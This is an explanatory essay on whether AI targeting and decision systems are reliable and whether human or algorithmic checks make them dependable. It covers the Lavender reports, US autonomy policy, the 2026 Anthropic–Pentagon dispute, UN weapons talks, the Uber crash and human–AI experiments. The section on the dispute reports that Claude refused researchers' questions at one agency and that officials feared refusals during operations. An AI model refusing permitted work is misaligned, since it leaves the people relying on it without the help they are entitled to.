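In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, reported on an Israeli targeting tool called Lavender. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on signs such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

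According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found that about 90% were correct, and then approved the tool for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The officers also said the army often bombed the men at home, and that in the first weeks it allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

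The army denied the central claim, telling *The Guardian* that it had no artificial intelligence system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. *The Guardian* also published the officers' accounts, but it received them from Abraham, so its report does not independently confirm them.

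Other evidence has since supported parts of the story. *The Guardian* reported on a 2023 talk in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups in Gaza. The officer's account is hard to reconcile with the army's denial, although the officer stressed that people made the final decisions. In December 2024 *The Washington Post* described Lavender as a machine-learning tool that scored people, and *The New York Times* reported an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike.

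Israel therefore very likely had software that scored people in roughly this way. But the figures of a 10% error rate and 20-second reviews still come only from anonymous officers. The army has released neither the sample nor the method behind the check, and no outsider has audited the tool.

### Why the error rate is so hard to define

If the 10% figure were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would not have been militants. That is fewer than 2 in every 1,000 of the more than two million non-militants in Gaza. A tool can correctly clear more than 99.8% of non-militants and still put thousands of them on a target list.

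Lavender's accuracy depends on what the army counted as correct. Suppose a tool marks 100 people, of whom 60 fight for an organisation, 30 work for a police force or ministry it runs, and 10 have no connection with it. The tool is right 90% of the time if "militant" means any member of the organisation, but only 60% if it means a fighter. In guidance from 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the narrower view that members of an armed group lose their protection as civilians only if their continuing role is to fight. Israel has long disputed how that line applies to the Hamas-run police. One of Abraham's sources said the developers had trained Lavender partly on data about employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

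The training method also makes errors hard to measure. Human Rights Watch concluded from the Unit 8200 talk that the software used "positive-unlabelled learning". Developers give such a system examples of known militants and a large group of people whose status they don't know, and it picks out people in that group who resemble the known militants. Since nobody has established who in the group is a civilian, the developers cannot use these data to measure directly how often the system wrongly marks civilians as militants.

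Analysts' checks help only if the analysts have better information than the tool. If they compare its output with the intelligence files it learned from, they will repeat any mistakes in those files. After a strike, no one can question the target, and Abraham's sources said that the army did not routinely check whom it had killed when the target was a junior militant. The army may also never learn of militants the tool missed.

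The sources also said that officers accepted lower scores when they ran short of targets. An error rate measured on the original list would then be too low for the later list, because people with lower scores are presumably less likely to be militants. Even when the name is correct, a strike can cause a wrongful death if the man has left home by the time the bomb falls on his family.

### What American policy requires

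The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require someone to approve every attack. A commander might satisfy it by deciding where and when to activate a weapon, and against what kind of target.

The military must test an autonomous weapon's hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, before using it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. Its designers must minimise the chance of an unintended attack and the harm one could cause. If the system changes, for example through machine learning, it needs testing again. Senior officials must review most new autonomous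 weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defences that a human supervises, including those that protect bases against sudden missile attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

These are sensible requirements, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate and does not require the military to publish the results. By the rule of three, confirming that a system meets even a limit of one wrong target in 1,000 attacks would take about 3,000 realistic trials without an error. The enemy could then make those trials much less relevant by changing vehicles or tactics. The directive covers weapons, so software that only proposes names to an officer is largely outside its special review.

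### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, reliability became part of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which was supplying it with its Claude models. The Pentagon wanted the models to be available for "all lawful uses". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* explains that Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. He thought they might still prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable. No public test shows how well a frontier model chooses targets, but his judgment fits research in much safer settings, where AI agents often fail when they repeat a task they have just completed.

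The Pentagon said that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a company should not dictate its operational decisions. This is a serious argument, since elected governments, unlike their suppliers, answer for how they wage war. The Pentagon was also concerned about reliability. It feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved such problems.

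A model can fail its user by refusing a lawful order, or by obeying one and picking the wrong target. A contract that permits every lawful use doesn't make the model any better at telling soldiers from civilians.

After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon bar a company's products from its contracts. He issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic sued under each of the two laws involved, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C.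 Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law does not require hostile intent from the supplier, and that the judges attributed the ban to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy.

The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products. In October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with support from 17 former national security officials, who argued that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. Neither ruling settles whether Amodei was right about the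 technology.

### The United Nations talks

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one country can block a rule.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements for a possible agreement. In a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair says that the text requires human judgement and control to ensure that weapons comply with the law of war, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. None of the elements he describes sets a limit on errors.

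Governments already disagree about what this text means. Turkey said, in another United Nations transcript, that the text sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control. Austria said that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result fell well below its expectations.

In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five that voted against. All five would matter a great deal to any treaty, since several are developing such weapons.

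The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the parties gave the expert group two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC, which regretted the outcome, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest. Governments would still have to decide how predictable a weapon must be and how to show that it meets that standard.

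### Could machines spare civilians?

Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce harm to civilians. Readers can take the argument seriously even if they distrust Russia's motives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine does not fire out of fear or revenge, and that it can risk waiting for a clearer view because it does not need to protect itself.

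People also make terrible mistakes. In August 2021 American forces watched a car in Kabul for hours, concluded that its driver was a terrorist, and killed ten civilians, including seven children, in a drone strike. The driver worked for an aid organisation. A system that recognised such mistakes more often than people do would save lives.

Evidence that such a system exists is missing. Two of the few public figures on target recognition are discouraging. According to *Defense One*, an American air force general told a conference in 2021 that an experimental program for finding missiles was right perhaps 25% of the time when it received images from a new angle, although its confidence was 90%. In 2024 *Bloomberg* reported that soldiers in one American unit identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.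 Newer software may be much better, but nobody has published a comparable test of it.

A more accurate system could still kill more civilians if it led an army to attack more often. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 a day. A year at that pace would produce 730 times as many targets. Even if the new system cut the share of wrong targets by 99%, it would produce about seven times as many wrong targets as before.

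Public evidence cannot show whether systems that choose targets are improving, because no army has published counts of their targets and errors. The known cases cannot show change over time either, because they involve different tasks. Patriot classified objects in the air, while Lavender reportedly scored people from their data. Better recognition of tanks would be real progress, but it would be little evidence that software can identify a fighter who dresses, travels and uses a phone like his neighbours.

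## Does a check by a human or a second system make the decision dependable?

Armies answer doubts about targeting software by saying that officers approve its proposals, and hospitals and police forces say much the same about their staff. Some engineers would use a second algorithm as the check. Either check can remove most of a system's errors, but only if it catches the errors the system tends to make and seldom overturns correct decisions. In experiments, people working with an AI system have on average done worse than whichever of the two performs better alone.

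### How many errors remain

Suppose a system gets 1% of its yes-or-no decisions wrong, or 100 in 10,000. If a checker catches 90% of the errors, 10 remain, which is 0.1% of all decisions.

This assumes the checker is equally good at catching every error, but a blurred scan is hard for both the software and the radiologist. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are in hard cases, where the radiologist catches only 20%, and the other 40 are in easy ones, where she catches 95%. She then misses 48 hard errors and 2 easy ones, so 50 remain. A hospital that had tested her only on easy cases would expect 5 to remain.

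Checkers also overturn correct decisions. With e for the system's error rate, c for the share of errors caught and f for the share of correct decisions wrongly overturned, the error rate after the check is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

The table shows what happens in 10,000 decisions if the checker catches 90% of errors and wrongly overturns one correct decision in 200:

| | System wrong 1% of the time | System wrong 0.1% of the time |
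|---|---|---|
| Errors before the check | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the checker misses | 10 | 1 |
| Errors the checker adds | about 50 | about 50 |
| Errors after the check | about 60 | about 51 |

The same checker removes 40% of the weaker system's errors but makes the better system five times worse. As a system improves, its checker can make fewer false overrides before it adds more errors than it removes.

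An error count gives every error equal weight, though some do far more harm than others. Wrongly holding back an air strike usually does less harm than wrongly approving one, so an army might reasonably accept many cases in which a person wrongly overrides a recommendation to strike. Spain's rule that police may raise a VioGén risk rating but not lower it follows similar reasoning, since an officer's override may waste protection but cannot reduce what a woman receives.

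### Why supervisors stop checking

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission and errors of commission, according to a definition cited in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025). A nurse makes an error of omission if she overlooks a sick patient because no alarm sounded, and an error of commission if she gives a treatment because the software wrongly recommended it. The bias is hard to avoid because trusting a good system is usually right, and someone who has checked 500 correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

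Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why better machines can make this problem worse. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. She cites research showing that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

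Operators who rarely control the process also lose the skill to do so, yet they must take over when it behaves abnormally and needs more skill than usual. They may not know enough about its current state either. In plants run by hand, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must act within seconds has no time for that. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human help, may require the most spending on operator training.

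She also questions whether people can check a computer's decisions at all. If a company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, it is unclear how a person could know which of the computer's answers to reject. This objection is strong when the checker has only the information given to the computer, but weaker when the checker has other information, such as what a patient has just said.

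Evidence from medicine suggests that skills can fade after people start working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than they had before its introduction. The study compared two periods and did not assign AI at random, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of the fall. It also does not show that patients did worse when doctors used the AI. But a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the software's misses cannot assume that they will stay as good at it as they were before.

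Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. She thinks only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the plant.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

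| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
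| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because that system's radar might have interfered with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

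Avoiding a collision therefore depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a system's failures when failures are rare.

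Watching television at the wheel is misconduct, which goes beyond the gradual loss of attention that Bainbridge described. But a company that gives people a task they are known to do badly should expect some of them to stop doing it. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. Regular review of the videos could have exposed such behaviour.

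The two safeguards probably also weakened each other. Uber's engineers limited the software's emergency braking because they expected the operator to brake, and the operator could look away because the software usually drove without needing help. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that triggers an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds.

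### People and AI against the better of the two

In most hospitals and police stations, the checker sees the system's answer and then makes the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments, more than 95% of whose human–AI combinations worked roughly this way. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The results below are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive figure means that the combination did better:

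| Combination compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, on tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, on tasks such as writing or making images | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

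AI usually improved people's work, but when the AI was better at the task than they were, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, on sorting pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, found a similar pattern in the earlier studies it reviewed, where people with AI help were never more accurate than the AI alone.

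Developers often try to help the checker by showing how confident the AI is or why it gave its answer. Across the 106 experiments, neither made a significant difference.

These experiments undermine the common assumption that a human check makes a good system more accurate. Even the Swedish mammography trial did not test the AI alone, so it showed only that radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it. But the results do not mean that hospitals should remove the doctor wherever software scores higher. The participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, and an average score can hide a rare catastrophe that a person would have prevented. A hospital also may not know whether the doctor or the software is better. As Hatherley points out, the answer can differ between the whole population, the local community and patients with a particular disease.

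### When an update changes a familiar system

People who work with a system for long enough learn when to trust it. A radiologist might notice that her software is excellent on lungs but poor on ribs. An update can suddenly make this knowledge wrong. Hatherley cites research in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with an AI system until they had learned how the new version behaved.

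This can happen even when the update makes the system more accurate. Suppose the old version is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 930. The new version might correct 30 old errors and introduce none, or it might correct 100 and introduce 70, all in cases where users have learned to rely on the system. Researchers distinguish these updates with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. The score is 100% for the first update and 92% for the second, although both new versions are 93% accurate.

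A developer could aim for a high score, but might then have to reject a version that makes fewer errors overall. Hatherley finds that other remedies also have limits. A doctor may learn from a short notice about the changes that accuracy rose by three points, but this may not help her decide whether to believe the diagnosis in front of her. Software that explains the change can only approximate the reasons for it and may give users false confidence.

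Hospitals can retrain Epic's second sepsis model on their own records, so a doctor who moves to another hospital may find that the model behaves differently, as it might after an update.

### A second algorithm as the check

A second algorithm does not get bored. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, proposed using one to decide when to call a person. They ran two image-recognition networks on 50,000 photographs and flagged the 23% on which the networks' top answers differed. They did not recruit anyone to check these photographs, but assumed that a person would always get them right:

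| Method | Photographs classified wrongly |
|---|---|
| Main network alone | 25.2% |
| Both networks' answers combined | 24.4% |
| Person checks a random 23% | 19.3% |
| Person checks the disagreements | 10.7% |

On an easier measure, which counts an answer as correct if it is among the network's top five, errors fell from 8.0% to 2.8%.

This method can improve the result even though every checker makes some mistakes. The main network was wrong on 62% of the disputed photographs, so anyone who was right on more than 38% of them would lower the error rate. A person who was right on 90% of them would bring the overall error rate to about 13%. The method works well because it sends people the cases the system is most likely to get wrong.

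The remaining 10.7% are photographs for which both networks gave the same wrong answer, so nobody would have checked them. The main network was wrong on 25.2% of photographs and the other on 29.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 7.3%, and their wrong answers would often have differed.

Fridman and colleagues also tried the method on Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. They trained a second network to steer and measured how far its steering differed from Autopilot's over one second. They used this difference to predict, with 90.4% accuracy, whether Autopilot would disengage or the driver would take over in the next five seconds. But in their test, half the moments came just before a disengagement. Their recordings contain 6,500 disengagements in 420 hours, so only about 2% of driving time falls within five seconds before one. If the method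 is wrong 9.6% of the time in both situations, only about one warning in six would be correct in ordinary driving, and drivers might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson found the same problem in 27 separately written versions of a program, which failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This happens because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000, so with independent failures both would fail on 1 in a million. But both fail on 1 in 100 hard inputs, which is 1 in 10,000 of all inputs, or 100 times as often.

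Models trained on similar data are likely to have this problem too, and they can also learn the same false pattern. Two models trained to predict health costs would probably both underestimate how much help a sick Black patient needs, and their agreement would make the error look more credible. In the Fragile Families Challenge, teams using very different methods made their largest errors on the same children. An image altered to fool one network often fools another.

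A second model is a better check if it uses different information, such as radar instead of a camera, than if it only has a different design. Even then, a developer has to measure how often the two models fail together.

### What a checker needs

A human checker needs enough time to reach her own judgement. The 20 seconds that an Israeli officer reportedly spent on each name from Lavender would not be enough. It helps if she records her opinion before seeing the system's answer, but this can take as long as deciding without the system. Spending less effort on easy cases, as the Swedish trial did by giving most scans a single reader, leaves more time for difficult ones.

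The person checking the decision also needs information that the system did not have. A doctor can examine the patient, and a police officer can question the neighbours, but an analyst who only rereads the software's files gets no new information.

The person checking a system must be able to refuse its answer in practice. Dietterich's *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* draws on studies of air traffic control, nuclear plants and aircraft carriers. In a crisis, the best of these organisations let the person with the most expertise decide, regardless of rank, and they treat near misses as signs of a fault in the system. Hospitals have adopted similar ideas, such as allowing anyone on a surgical team to halt an operation. But a formal right to refuse may not be enough. For example, a Spanish officer who overrides a low VioGén score has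 to justify the extra protection, while one who follows the score can blame the software if it proves wrong.

Finally, checkers need to find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. Only 10 included experiments in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, human–AI combinations scored +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the gap. The experiments may also understate what experienced staff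 can do, because they typically gave people about 30 cases in one session with no practice.

Feedback is often slow or missing in life-and-death work, where a doctor may never hear about a cancer she missed. A hospital could mix old cases with known outcomes into the current ones, including some that the software got wrong, and tell staff the answers afterwards. This would also show how many of the software's errors staff catch and how many of its correct answers they overturn. But Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate, so the hospital could include only a few of the software's errors at a time and would need many months to get a reliable result.
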